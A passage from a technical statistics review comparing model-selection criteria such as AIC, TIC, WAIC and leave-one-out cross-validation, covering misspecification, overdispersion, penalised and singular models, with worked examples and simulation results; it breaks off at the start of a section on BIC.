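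In one of their simulations, the outcome had 20 categories and there were 300 observations. The true expected loss per observation was 5.36 for a linear model fitted as if the outcome were continuous, and 5.42 for a model of the categories. The approximate leave-one-out criterion averaged 5.36 and 5.41. An ordinary AIC averaged 5.62 and 5.41, which ranked the models in the wrong order, because it compared a density for a continuous outcome with a probability for a category. Most of the improvement came from scoring both models on the same scale, since adding the parameter count to the in-sample loss on the category scale did almost as well as the trace formula.

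This argument requires smooth functions. The theorem of Dæhlen and colleagues therefore excludes absolute error, the error rate of a classifier and the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients. They expect extending it to these cases to be difficult.

### Noise that cancels in a comparison

The leave-one-out correction is of order 1/n per observation, but on a single sample the leave-one-out score differs from the expected loss by an amount of order 1/√n. Dæhlen and colleagues conclude that, except on average, cross-validation is too imprecise to separate estimators whose expected losses differ only by order 1/n.

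The premise is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the shared noise cancels in a comparison, as it does for AIC. Suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. One model fixes the mean at 0, and its score is Σyᵢ², which equals S + nȳ². The other estimates the mean, and its leave-one-out score is S(n/(n − 1))². The second minus the first is

S[(n/(n − 1))² − 1] − nȳ² ≈ 2 − nȳ².

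The term nȳ² is the square of a standard normal variable, so it has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The difference therefore averages 1, the same amount that estimating an unnecessary mean adds, on average, to the error on new data. Each score has a standard deviation of about 10 with 50 observations and about 100 with 5,000, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.4 in both cases.

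Stone's note ends with a general result for two nested models that are both true. If the larger has d extra parameters, its summed leave-one-out log score minus that of the smaller tends to ½χ² − d, where χ² has d degrees of freedom. On the −2 scale this is 2d − χ², with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The mean and standard deviation are of the same order and neither grows with the sample size, so leave-one-out keeps choosing the larger model in a fixed share of samples however much data there are. The in-sample loss would choose it every time. Dæhlen and colleagues prove that tuning a model on the in-sample loss is equivalent in large samples to tuning it on the leave-one-out loss, but acknowledge that the proof fails when every setting leads to the same best fit.

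When the best fits differ, the cancellation is only partial, but the difference in expected loss is larger. Commenges and colleagues show that the difference between two scores is then approximately normal, with a spread usually much smaller than that of either score. They applied this to repeated test results from 2,914 older people in France who took the Mini Mental State Examination, a test of memory and reasoning. The loss per person was 15.57 for a model with 18 parameters and 15.53 for one with 44, a difference of 0.040 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.061).

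Wager's *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection* (2019) shows the same thing for flexible methods and squared error, with the data divided into folds. He simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,600 observations and ten predictors, and compared a regression forest, which averages many decision trees, with gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another. The forest predicted noticeably better. The distributions of the two methods' cross-validation scores across datasets were nearly indistinguishable, but the difference between the scores within each dataset consistently favoured the forest.

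Wager's explanation splits the cross-validation error into three parts. The first is the squared noise in the outcomes, which cancels because it is the same for every method. The second is the method's excess error, which is what we want to compare. The third is a cross term between the noise and the method's mistakes. If the typical size of those mistakes shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the cross term becomes negligible beside the excess error, and cross-validation picks the better method with probability tending to one. If they shrink at the rate 1/√n, as they do for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, the cross term and the excess error are of the same order. This is Stone's case, and the one in which the pessimism of Dæhlen and colleagues is closest to justified.

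### The error of the model in hand

Cross-validation does worse at judging the particular fit that the analyst is about to use. Let Q be n(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ̂ − θ*), which is large when the estimate has landed far from θ*. It is approximately both the gain on the old data and the loss on new data. In the notation of the TIC derivation, where L is the loss on the sample and D the expected loss on n new observations,

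D(θ̂) ≈ D(θ*) + Q,

LOO ≈ L(θ*) − Q + 2 × trace(J⁻¹K).

An estimate that falls unusually far from θ* has a higher out-of-sample error but a lower LOO estimate of that error. If we measure each from the loss at θ*, the two differences add up to 2 × trace(J⁻¹K) in every large sample, so when one is higher than usual, the other is lower by the same amount. In the example of the mean with a true variance of 1, an estimate two standard errors from the true mean predicts worse than the true mean by 4, but LOO makes it look better by 2.

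Watanabe proved the corresponding result for Bayesian prediction in 2010. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, calls it a weakness that many statisticians may not know about, and gives a simulation with 200 datasets of 200 observations each. The model approximated a matrix by a product of two smaller ones, was correctly specified, and had 28 free parameters. On the −2 scale, the excess loss on new data averaged 28.4 (standard deviation 7.6), and the leave-one-out estimate of it averaged 27.6 (standard deviation 7.2). The averages add up to 56, twice the number of parameters, as the theory predicts. The root-mean-square gap between the excess loss and its estimate within a dataset was 14.8, which is what a perfect negative correlation produces. If the two had been uncorrelated, it would have been about 10.5.

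This negative correlation seems to conflict with the theorem of Bates and colleagues that, for least squares, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fit's own error, given the predictor values. But the correlation appears only after we subtract L(θ*), which the analyst can't compute without knowing θ*. For the mean, L(μ*) = S + Q, so adding it back cancels Q and LOO depends on S alone. With normal data S and Q are independent, so LOO is uncorrelated with the error of the fit. The same holds for regression, because the leverage formula contains only residuals and predictor values. Bates and colleagues also show that cross-validation has a larger mean squared error when it estimates the error of a single fit than when it estimates the average over fits at the same predictor values. The increase is exactly the variance of the fits' own errors.

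When models are compared, the unknown term can cancel, and then the negative correlation matters. An unnecessary parameter lowers LOO in just those samples where estimating it increases prediction error the most, as Findley found for AIC. This effect becomes unimportant when the extra parameter improves the best possible fit by much more than the error added by estimating it.

As a partial remedy, Watanabe suggests splitting the sample in half, computing the leave-one-out loss on the first half, scoring the second half with the model fitted to the first, and averaging the two. After rescaling for the smaller sample, the estimated excess loss over the best-fitting parameter has half the variance it has under ordinary leave-one-out in regular models, and in the simulation the typical gap fell from 14.8 to 12.4. The rescaling applies only to this excess, so it doesn't improve the estimate of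 a single model's total loss. Watanabe also warns that the method may be no better than leave-one-out for choosing a prior within one fixed model, where the differences are smaller still.

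## What correct specification changes

When a model is wrong, TIC's penalty of 2 × trace(J⁻¹K) can be larger or smaller than AIC's 2p, by an amount that depends on what is wrong with the model. In the three ordinary models below, the calculation takes a few lines. (Correlated observations and penalised estimates also move the trace away from p.)

### Heavy and light tails

A normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance v has p = 2. The first derivatives of one observation's log-likelihood are (y − μ)/v for the mean and ((y − μ)² − v)/(2v²) for the variance. The first of these has variance 1/v, and J has the same entry, so the mean counts as exactly one parameter whatever the shape of the data. For v, the entry of K is (κ − 1)/(4v²), where κ is the kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance), and the entry of J is 1/(2v²). J has no off-diagonal entries, so

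trace(J⁻¹K) = 1 + (κ − 1)/2,

or (1 + κ)/2.

| True distribution | Kurtosis | Trace | TIC penalty | AIC penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Normal | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 4 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 5 | 10 | 4 |

The variance estimate is an average of squared deviations, and in heavy-tailed data a few large deviations dominate it. With four or fewer degrees of freedom, the t distribution has infinite kurtosis, so the formula gives no finite penalty.

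This often doesn't change which model is chosen. In a linear regression with independent errors of constant variance, each coefficient counts as one parameter, as the mean does here. Only the variance counts for more, and it adds about the same amount to the penalty of every candidate with similar residuals. Heavy tails affect the ranking when the candidates have different numbers of variance parameters, or when a normal model is compared with a model from another family.

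### Unequal variances

Suppose we have 100 observations in two groups and estimate a mean for each group, assuming a common variance. One group has 10 observations with a true variance of 9, and the other has 90 with a variance of 1. The optimism in squared error is twice the sum of the covariances between each observation and its own fitted value. In a group of m observations, each has a weight of 1/m in the group mean, so each covariance is 1/m of the group's variance, and the m covariances add up to that variance. The optimism is therefore 2 × (9 + 1) = 20.

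Mallows's Cp would estimate the optimism as 2qσ², with one σ² for all the data. The average variance is 1.8, so two means give 2 × 2 × 1.8 = 7.2, about a third of the correct value of 20. If we swap the group sizes, so that 90 observations have a variance of 9, the optimism is still 20, but the average variance rises to 8.2 and the formula gives 32.8.

The error can change which model is selected. Suppose the data are normal, the groups have equal true means, and we compare the two-mean model with a single-mean model. When the small group is the noisy one, the unnecessary second mean lowers the residual sum of squares by 8.2 times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Cp, with σ² set to the average variance, selects the two-mean model if the reduction exceeds 3.6, which happens in 51% of samples. The correct penalty is 16.4, which would lower the rate to 16%, the same as for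 AIC with a correct model. When the large group is the noisy one, Cp requires a reduction of 16.4 when the correct threshold is 3.6, and it selects the two-mean model in about one sample in 400. It would then also reject a second mean that improved predictions.

Leave-one-out handles both cases, although its formula has no term for unequal variances. In the first case, leaving out an observation multiplies its error by 10/9 in the small group and 90/89 in the large one. This adds 21.0 to the in-sample squared error on average, slightly more than 20 because each held-out prediction uses 9 or 89 observations rather than 10 or 90. TIC's correction, with sample averages in place of J and K, is 18.2.

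*Model selection by resampling penalization* (2009) analyses the same distortion in regressions that fit a constant within each interval of a predictor. Parameter counting multiplies each interval's contribution by the number of intervals times the interval's share of the data. In the example, this factor is 0.2 for the noisy group and 1.8 for the quiet one. The paper recommends avoiding penalties like Cp when the noise varies and the data are spread unevenly, and estimating the penalty by resampling.

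By contrast, *Slope heuristics and V-Fold model selection in heteroscedastic regression* (2015) reports simulations in which Cp did slightly better than cross-validation in many settings, with both equal and unequal variances. But the cross-validation was two-fold, which fits each model to only half the data, and the paper gives this as a likely reason for the result. The result is therefore weak evidence against leave-one-out. Another approach is to weight observations according to their variances. In *On Measuring Model Complexity in Heteroscedastic Linear Regression* (2022), an estimate of out-of-sample error based on such weights varied less than leave-one-out or five-fold cross-validation. This estimate requires weights, and the paper treats wrong weights as a separate problem.

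### Counts that vary too much

The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. Real counts usually vary more, which is called overdispersion. Burnham and Anderson (2002) give the example of Canada geese, which often mate for life, so a pair behaves almost as one individual. If geese always came in pairs and the number of pairs were Poisson, the variance of the number of birds would be twice its mean. *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (2026) lists omitted covariates and clustering as causes of overdispersion, and *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) treats it as typical of disease surveillance data.

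Let the variance be c times the mean. For a Poisson model with a single mean λ, the first derivative of the log-likelihood is y/λ − 1. Its variance K is c/λ, while J is 1/λ, so the parameter counts as c parameters. In a Poisson regression with the mean correctly modelled, the same factor multiplies the whole matrix. Then K = cJ, the trace is cp, and the TIC penalty is 2cp. Dividing the whole criterion by c leaves the ranking of models unchanged and gives

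QAIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood / ĉ + 2p,

where ĉ is an estimate of c. The Q is for quasi-likelihood, the name for a log-likelihood divided by the dispersion in this way.

The usual estimate, ĉ, divides each squared residual by its fitted mean, then divides the sum by the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. Burnham and Anderson insist on using the ĉ from the largest candidate model for every candidate. If each model had its own ĉ, a badly fitting model would have a large one, and dividing its log-likelihood by that value would hide the bad fit. They expect c to lie between 1 and about 4, and read values of 6 to 10 as a sign that the model of the mean is inadequate. They also count ĉ as a parameter, which adds 2 to every candidate's score.

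Ignoring overdispersion makes AIC choose models that are too large. A useless coefficient lowers the −2 log-likelihood by c times a chi-squared variable, and AIC keeps it whenever the reduction exceeds 2. That happens in 16% of large samples when c = 1, in 37% when c = 2.5, and in 48% when c = 4.

QAIC divides the loss by ĉ, so we can't compare it with the AIC of a model that includes the extra variance, such as the negative binomial. That comparison needs the Poisson model's undivided TIC. QAIC also assumes that the excess variance is proportional to the mean, which may not hold. If each individual has its own Poisson rate, as in *A simulation study comparing likelihood and non-likelihood approaches* (2008), the variance is the mean plus a multiple of its square, so counts with large means are more overdispersed than counts with small ones. A single ĉ still seems good enough in many cases.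 Burnham and Anderson cite a 1993 comparison by Liang and McCullagh on five datasets, in which detailed modelling of the overdispersion clearly beat a single ĉ in only one.

### When the penalty decides the choice

All these corrections stay the same size as n increases, while the effect of a bad fit grows with n. Suppose we compare a normal model with a Laplace model on Laplace data. TIC penalises the normal model by 7 and AIC by 4, a difference of 3. The best-fitting normal distribution is worse than the Laplace by about 0.145 per observation on the −2 log-likelihood scale. With 20 observations the misfit adds up to 2.9, about the same as the difference between the penalties. With 1,000 observations it adds up to 145, and both penalties lead to the same choice of model.

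This holds generally. For factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that the likelihood loss of an inferior model is linear in n. Any penalty that grows more slowly than n therefore eventually excludes it. For a class of continuous-time models, *Akaike-type information criterion of SEM for jump-diffusion processes based on high-frequency data* (2025) proves that the probability of choosing a misspecified candidate tends to zero if a correct one is available.

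The size of the penalty matters only between models that fit about equally well. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) quantifies how wrong a small model can be and still be worth using. When the wider model has one extra parameter, the small model is still worth using if the parameter's true value is within one standard error of the value the small model fixes it at. Standard errors shrink like 1/√n, so a fixed departure that equals one standard error at n = 100 equals two at n = 400 and ten at n = 10,000.

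Misfit can settle the matter only if some candidate is free of it. Every Poisson regression for the geese has the same wrong variance. The effect of that error is nearly the same for all of them, so it mostly cancels when they are compared, and they differ mainly in how well they model the mean. For a weak predictor that difference is a few units, and the factor c matters for it at any sample size. Similarly, in the two-group example, Cp still accepts the unnecessary second mean in 51% of samples as both groups grow in proportion.

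### False models with J = K

Correct specification implies J = K, but J = K doesn't imply correct specification. A variable that equals 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each has mean 0, variance 1, no skewness and a kurtosis of 3. A normal model for this variable is badly misspecified, yet J = K exactly and parameter counting gives the right large-sample penalty. In the two-group example with 50 observations in each group, J and K differ, but the errors for the two means offset each other. The average variance is 5, so counting gives the correct value, 2 × 2 × 5 = 20.

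Leave-one-out exceeds the in-sample loss by about 2 × trace(J⁻¹K), so half the excess estimates the trace, and an analyst can compare it with p. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026) describes a test based on this idea that Presnell and Boos proposed in 2004. *Generalized G-estimation and Model Selection* (2017) makes a similar suggestion for models of treatment effects. In its simulations, a related trace term became much larger when both parts of the model were wrong or the errors were skewed. A trace far from p is good evidence of misspecification. If the trace is near p, the parameter count is about the right penalty, but the model may still predict poorly, as in the example of the three-valued variable.

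### The argument over TIC

AIC is far more common than TIC, partly out of habit. Hermansen, Hjort and Kjesbu (2026), in *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index*, remark that people often use AIC without concern for its motivation. But Burnham and Anderson have reasons for preferring AIC, which they call "a parsimonious approach to TIC" in *Multimodel Inference* (2004). They accept that TIC is more general but recommend it only when the sample is very large. With 20 parameters, J and K are 20 × 20 matrices, and errors in estimating them can make the choice of model unstable. Burnham and Anderson regard p as a simple and stable estimate of the trace, excellent when the model is good. When the model is poor, so is the estimate, but then the bad fit dominates the criterion.

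The argument from bad fit works for the normal and Laplace models above, but not when all the candidates have the same defect. Burnham and Anderson allow for this in their advice on counts. QAIC is TIC with the trace estimated as ĉp, so they correct for K ≠ J when they have a stable way to do it, and their disagreement with supporters of TIC is mostly about estimation.

Estimating the TIC penalty is easier than the size of the matrices suggests, because it requires only the trace of J⁻¹K, not each entry of K. This trace is a sample average of the terms sᵢᵀJ⁻¹sᵢ from the leave-one-out argument. The average is noisy mainly when a few observations have very large first derivatives sᵢ, as happens with heavy tails, or when p is large relative to n, which also makes the estimate of J unreliable.

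The objection that TIC is too noisy also casts doubt on leave-one-out, whose correction is nearly the same sample average and so depends on the same few observations. Leave-one-out does avoid computing K, and it captures the effect of deleting an observation exactly. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) groups TIC with cross-validation and the bootstrap as high-variance methods, and AIC with the more biased ones. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that AIC is sometimes better than TIC because it takes little computation and varies little. Ding and colleagues argue for TIC on computational grounds, because it needs one fit while leave-one-out generally needs n.

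### Simulations

*Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* tests the estimated penalty on the normal model with unknown mean and variance. Its author, Genshiro Kitagawa, computed the true optimism from between a million and a hundred million simulated datasets for each setting. On the −2 scale, the averages are:

| Data | n | True optimism | AIC penalty | Average estimated TIC penalty |
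|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 4.54 | 4 | 3.77 |
| Normal | 100 | 4.12 | 4 | 3.94 |
| Normal | 400 | 4.03 | 4 | 3.99 |
| Laplace | 25 | 7.75 | 4 | 5.19 |
| Laplace | 100 | 7.15 | 4 | 6.33 |
| Laplace | 400 | 7.03 | 4 | 6.80 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 7.00 | 4 | 6.95 |

With normal data, TIC does slightly worse than AIC on average, and its penalty varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 at n = 25 and 0.45 at n = 100 (calculated from the exact variance of the sample kurtosis). With Laplace data, TIC is closer to the truth at every sample size, but at n = 25 it corrects only about a third of AIC's shortfall. Much of a heavy-tailed distribution's fourth moment comes from rare extreme values, which small samples usually lack. Kitagawa reports that at n = 25 the estimated fourth moment averaged 5.31, against a true value of 6, with a variance of 75 (a standard deviation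 of nearly 9). TIC's penalty is therefore least reliable in small, heavy-tailed samples, where AIC's is furthest from the truth.

Yanagihara, Yuan and colleagues (2006) also studied model choice in *A Class of Model Selection Criteria Based on Cross-Validation Method*. For each of six error distributions, they drew 10,000 samples of 20 observations on six correlated variables, one with a variance of 6 and the rest with a variance of 2. The three candidate models all assumed normality, and all were misspecified. One had a single variance and no correlation, another had a single variance and a single correlation, and the third had six separate variances and no correlation. The model with six variances predicted best when the errors were normal or uniform, and the model with a common correlation predicted best for the other four distributions, which had heavy tails.

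Kurtosis should matter here because the candidate models have different numbers of variances. With log-normal errors, the most heavy-tailed case, AIC understated the out-of-sample error of the six-variance model by 11.7% and that of the other two by less than 5%. It chose the six-variance model in 73% of samples, although that model predicted worst. On average, leave-one-out cross-validation was within 0.8% of the out-of-sample error for all three models. Its estimates were noisier, with a root-mean-square error of 21.9% for the six-variance model against AIC's 13.8%, but it chose the best model in 42.5% of samples, compared with 27.1% for AIC. Over all six distributions, leave-one-out chose the best model in 48.8% of samples and AIC in 40.7%. With normal errors, AIC did slightly better, with 56.9% against 54.6%.

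TIC came last in the same simulation, choosing the best model 34.0% of the time, about as often as picking one of the three at random. But there is probably a mistake in the TIC calculations, so the result is weak evidence about TIC itself. In the single-variance model without correlation, the six means contribute exactly 12 to TIC's penalty, because the estimated variance is the average of the six sample variances. The variance parameter can only add to this, yet the reported averages for uniform errors imply a total penalty of about 11.6. The printed formula for TIC also includes the logarithm of a determinant, which does not belong in the penalty.

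Yanagihara and colleagues also derive the size of the remaining bias without relying on the simulation. On the −2 scale, leave-one-out overstates the out-of-sample error by about trace(J⁻¹K)/n. The corresponding term for TIC involves higher derivatives and higher moments of the data, so they expect its bias to be larger in small samples. They remove the leading bias of leave-one-out by giving the held-out observation a weight of about 1/(2n) in the fit instead of zero. In the simulation, this version chose the best model 49.1% of the time, a negligible gain over ordinary leave-one-out.

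## Penalised, singular and very large models

TIC and leave-one-out agree only if the estimate maximises the likelihood, the observations are independent, J is invertible, and the model has few parameters relative to n. Many commonly used models break at least one of these conditions. An analyst can still compute leave-one-out for them, so the question is which penalty, if any, still reproduces it.

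### Shrinkage and the effective number of parameters

A penalised fit maximises the log-likelihood minus a term that grows with the size of the coefficients, which pulls them towards zero. Ridge regression, the simplest case, minimises the residual sum of squares plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Each fitted value is still a weighted sum of the outcomes, so the optimism still depends on the total weight that outcomes have in their own fitted values. For ridge regression that total is

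Σ dⱼ² / (dⱼ² + λ),

where the dⱼ are the singular values of the predictor matrix, which measure how much the predictors vary in each of q perpendicular directions. Statisticians call this total the effective number of parameters, and it takes the place of q in Mallows's Cp. It equals q when λ is 0 and falls towards 0 as λ grows. If there are two directions, with dⱼ² of 90 and 10, and λ is 10, the model has 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 effective parameters. With ten times as much data and the same λ, it has 1.9. Shrinkage therefore changes the penalty noticeably only when λ is comparable to the information in the data about some direction.

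The lasso also shrinks its coefficients, but its effective number of parameters is the number of nonzero coefficients. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* suggests that this is because choosing which coefficients to keep adds complexity, which offsets the reduction from shrinkage.

For other likelihoods, the deletion argument changes only in the curvature, which is J + P/n instead of J, where P is the second derivative of the penalty. Leave-one-out then exceeds the in-sample loss by about 2 × trace((J + P/n)⁻¹K). Commenges and colleagues point out that the extra curvature makes this correction smaller than the one for maximum likelihood. In linear regression with a correct model, the trace again reduces to the ridge formula.

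In 1992, Moody generalised AIC to neural networks using an effective number of parameters. Liu proved in *Neural Network Model Selection Using Asymptotic Jackknife Estimator and Cross-Validation Method* that Moody's criterion agrees with cross-validation in large samples when the network minimises squared error plus a penalty. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true regression function and that the noise has constant variance, so it extends the large-sample agreement between cross-validation and AIC, not that between cross-validation and TIC.

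### Clustered data and other losses

For maximum likelihood, the network information criterion is another name for TIC. Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024), in *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, adapt it to clustered data, such as repeated measurements on hospital patients. To test a model meant for new patients, we should leave out whole patients, because a patient's other readings help predict the one left out. Qiu and colleagues therefore estimate K by summing each patient's first derivatives and then squaring the sums. If we estimate a mean from ten readings per patient, with a correlation of 0.5 between readings from the same patient, the ten derivatives tend to have the same sign, and the one parameter counts as 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 parameters. In simulations with 50 clusters of 2 to 150 observations, the clustered criterion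 approximated leave-one-cluster-out much more accurately than AIC or BIC did.

Ding and colleagues generalise TIC from the log score to any smooth loss. The model minimises the summed loss over the sample, and the criterion is

GTIC = summed loss + trace(J⁻¹K),

where J is now the expected second derivative of the loss and K the variance of its first derivative. If the loss is −2 times the log score, J doubles and K quadruples, which gives TIC.

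They also prove that GTIC is asymptotically efficient, meaning that the chosen model's prediction loss, divided by that of the best candidate, tends to one. The candidates may become larger and more numerous as n grows. The main assumptions are:

- The observations are independent and come from one distribution.
- Each candidate has a single, clearly separated best-fitting parameter, and the curvature there stays between two positive constants.
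- Every candidate remains wrong enough that its excess error shrinks more slowly than its number of parameters divided by n.

In Ding and colleagues' regression example, the largest candidate must also grow more slowly than n^(1/8), which is only 5.6 when n is a million. They think a more careful proof could relax the conditions, but the current theorem covers only models that grow very slowly. It also doesn't cover many of the neural networks they use to motivate it. If a network has more hidden units than it needs, some changes to its weights leave every prediction unchanged, and the curvature in those directions is zero.

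### Singular models

A model is regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix has an inverse; otherwise it is singular. Neural networks, normal mixtures and hidden Markov models are all singular. Suppose the model is a mixture of N(0, 1) with weight w and N(μ, 1) with weight 1 − w, and the data come from N(0, 1) alone. The model gives the true distribution when w = 1, whatever μ is, and when μ = 0, whatever w is, so the best-fitting parameters form two crossing lines. The expected log score is flat along these lines, so J has no inverse and the TIC penalty is undefined. According to Watanabe, the maximum likelihood estimate in such models often diverges, and when it doesn't, it can predict very badly.

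Bayesian prediction avoids picking one point on these lines, because it averages the model's densities over the posterior. On the −2 scale, the criterion for it is

WAIC = −2 Σ log E[f(yᵢ | θ)] + 2 Σ Var[log f(yᵢ | θ)],

where the mean and variance are over the posterior distribution of θ. Watanabe's proof that this agrees with Bayesian leave-one-out begins with an identity. The posterior without observation i is the full posterior reweighted by 1/f(yᵢ | θ), so the density that the remaining data give to yᵢ is 1/E[1/f(yᵢ | θ)]. Now define

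F(α) = Σ log E[f(yᵢ | θ)^α].

Leave-one-out is 2F(−1), the in-sample loss is −2F(1), and the WAIC penalty is 2F″(0). Since F(0) = 0, expanding both criteria around zero gives

LOO = −2F′ + F″ − F‴/3 + F⁗/12 + …

WAIC = −2F′ + F″ − F‴/3 − F⁗/12 + …

with every derivative taken at zero. The two first differ in the fourth derivative, which Watanabe shows is of order 1/n. No step inverts J. The proof does require a bounded set of parameters and a log-likelihood that is an analytic function of them. If the model is singular and also fails to contain the truth, it needs a further condition that holds in some cases and not in others.

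In a singular model, the number of parameters no longer determines the size of the error. Bayesian prediction in a regular model has an average excess loss of p on the −2 scale, compared with the best-fitting distribution. In a singular model the average is 2λ, where λ now stands for the real log canonical threshold. Apart from logarithmic factors, the prior probability that the expected loss is within ε of its minimum shrinks like ε^λ. In a regular model the parameters that meet this condition fill an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to √ε, so λ = p/2. In a singular model they surround whole lines or surfaces, and the region they fill shrinks more slowly, so λ is smaller. If we fit a × tanh(bx) to outcomes unrelated to x, the excess loss is roughly proportional to a²b² near zero, and λ is 1/2 rather than p/2 = 1.

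Watanabe tested the theory on a network with three inputs, three outputs, three hidden units and 18 parameters, although the true model needed only one hidden unit. He simulated 100 datasets of 200 observations and drew 2,000 posterior samples for each. On the −2 scale, the excess loss on new data averaged 10.6, far below the 18 expected of a regular model. The leave-one-out estimate averaged 11.9 and the WAIC estimate 11.1, and the two had a correlation of 0.996. The estimated λ was about 5.6. One form of the deviance information criterion (DIC), an older method, averaged about −14,000 because it evaluates the likelihood at the posterior mean, which can fit very badly even when the individual posterior samples fit well.

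### Parameters in proportion to observations

For least squares the leverages average q/n, so if the number of coefficients grows in proportion to n, the influence of a single observation never fades. Suppose the predictors are normally distributed, the linear model is correct, σ² is known and there are half as many coefficients as observations. In a large sample every leverage is then close to 1/2, and the squared errors per observation, in units of σ², are:

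| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| In-sample error | 0.5 |
| TIC, with sample averages for J and K | 1.0 |
| AIC or Cp | 1.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.0 |
| Actual error at new predictor values | 2.0 |

AIC and Cp correctly estimate the error at the old predictor values, which in this case is well below the error at new ones. TIC does worse, because it estimates the noise from residuals that the fit has already shrunk, and because it keeps only the first term of an expansion whose later terms are no longer small. WAIC similarly drops the later terms of a series. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* shows that, with normal errors, successive terms in that series shrink by a factor that corresponds to the leverage. At a leverage of 1/2, the dropped terms still matter.

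Leave-one-out uses no expansion, and fitting to n − 1 observations barely changes the ratio of data to parameters. Xu, Maleki and colleagues (2019) proved in *Consistent Risk Estimation in Moderately High-Dimensional Linear Regression* that, for penalised linear regression, the leave-one-out error per observation converges to the true error per observation when n/p tends to a constant above 1. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, extended the guarantee to regularised models with more parameters than observations, without assuming that most coefficients are zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Non-differentiable Penalties under High-dimensional Settings* (2024) covers non-differentiable penalties and bounds the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true error by a constant divided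 by n.

These theorems concern the prediction error of the particular fitted model. Bates and colleagues found that cross-validation cannot track this error. Both results hold, and they are consistent because the errors of individual fits in this regime cluster ever more tightly around their average. An estimate can therefore approach all of them without detecting which fits are better than usual.

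Xu and colleagues also simulated 800 observations on 400 independent predictors, with a noise variance of 2 and every coefficient equal to about 0.12. They used a smoothed version of the lasso and averaged over 50 samples. Two-, three- and five-fold cross-validation all overestimated the error, but by less as the number of folds rose. In a second experiment, with ridge regression and 1.25 observations per predictor, leave-one-out had negligible bias.

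This bias arises because holding out a fold leaves fewer observations for training. Five-fold cross-validation fits 400 coefficients to 640 observations. For ordinary least squares on the first design, the expected squared error on a new case is 4.0 with 800 observations, 4.01 with the 799 that leave-one-out uses, 5.3 with 640, about 8 with 533 and infinite with 400. A penalty reduces these differences but doesn't remove them. A biased estimate can still lead to the right choice of penalty. For example, in ridge regression with uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the best penalty strength is the same for any ratio of n to p.

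### Fast approximations to leave-one-out

Outside linear regression, exact leave-one-out generally takes n fits. One-step deletion starts from the full-data estimate and takes a single Newton step towards the estimate without observation i. If the loss l is a function of the residual eᵢ, the held-out residual is approximately

eᵢ + [l′(eᵢ) / l″(eᵢ)] × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where the leverage hᵢ now includes the curvature of the loss and of the penalty. For squared error this is the exact formula eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), and it holds for ridge regression too.

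The deletion argument behind TIC also moves the estimate by one step, but it leaves the deleted observation's own curvature in J. Liu's general formula subtracts that curvature, but Liu then drops the subtraction as negligible, which is safe when p/n is small. In the example with leverages of 1/2, omitting the subtraction gives an estimated error of 1.125 per observation, even if we score the shifted prediction exactly, and including it gives 2. Xu and colleagues proved that the full one-step formula is also consistent when n/p tends to a constant above 1. The formula requires the loss and the penalty to be twice differentiable, so Xu and colleagues smoothed the lasso.

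Bayesian leave-one-out can use a single set of posterior draws because of the identity in Watanabe's proof. The estimated held-out density of yᵢ is one divided by the average of 1/f(yᵢ | θ) over the draws. This is importance sampling with weights 1/f, so a few draws can dominate the estimate. If 999 draws give yᵢ a density of 0.1 and one gives it 0.0001, that one draw carries half the total weight and lowers the estimate from 0.1 to 0.05.

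For a normal linear model with known variance and a flat prior, the posterior variance of the mean for case i is hᵢσ², where hᵢ is the leverage, and the probability that a weight exceeds t falls roughly like t^(−1/hᵢ). The variance of the weights is therefore infinite when the leverage is 1/2 or more.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest weights for each observation. It then replaces those weights with typical values from the fitted distribution, which makes the estimate more stable. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, also indicates whether the estimate is reliable. The weights have finite variance only if the true shape k is below 0.5, and a finite mean only if k is below 1. Analysts commonly accept the estimate when k̂ is below about 0.7 and otherwise refit the model without that observation.

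In the normal linear model, k is the leverage, so with 0.8 coefficients per observation the diagnostic would flag nearly every case. A low k̂ also does not guarantee that the draws cover the whole posterior. Missing part of the posterior is a particular risk in singular models, and Watanabe ran the sampler ten times per dataset from different starting points to reduce it.

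## BIC and cross-validation with large held-out parts

TIC, AIC and leave-one-out all estimate the error of a model fitted to about n observations. BIC's penalty per parameter, ln n, exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 once n reaches 8. The heavier penalty corresponds to a different prediction error, which also includes the errors of models fitted to much smaller samples. Cross-validation that holds out a large part of the data differs from AIC for the same reason.

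### BIC as an approximate marginal likelihood

A Bayesian comparison of models needs a prior density w(θ) for the parameters of each one. The marginal likelihood is the density that the model and its prior together give to the whole dataset,

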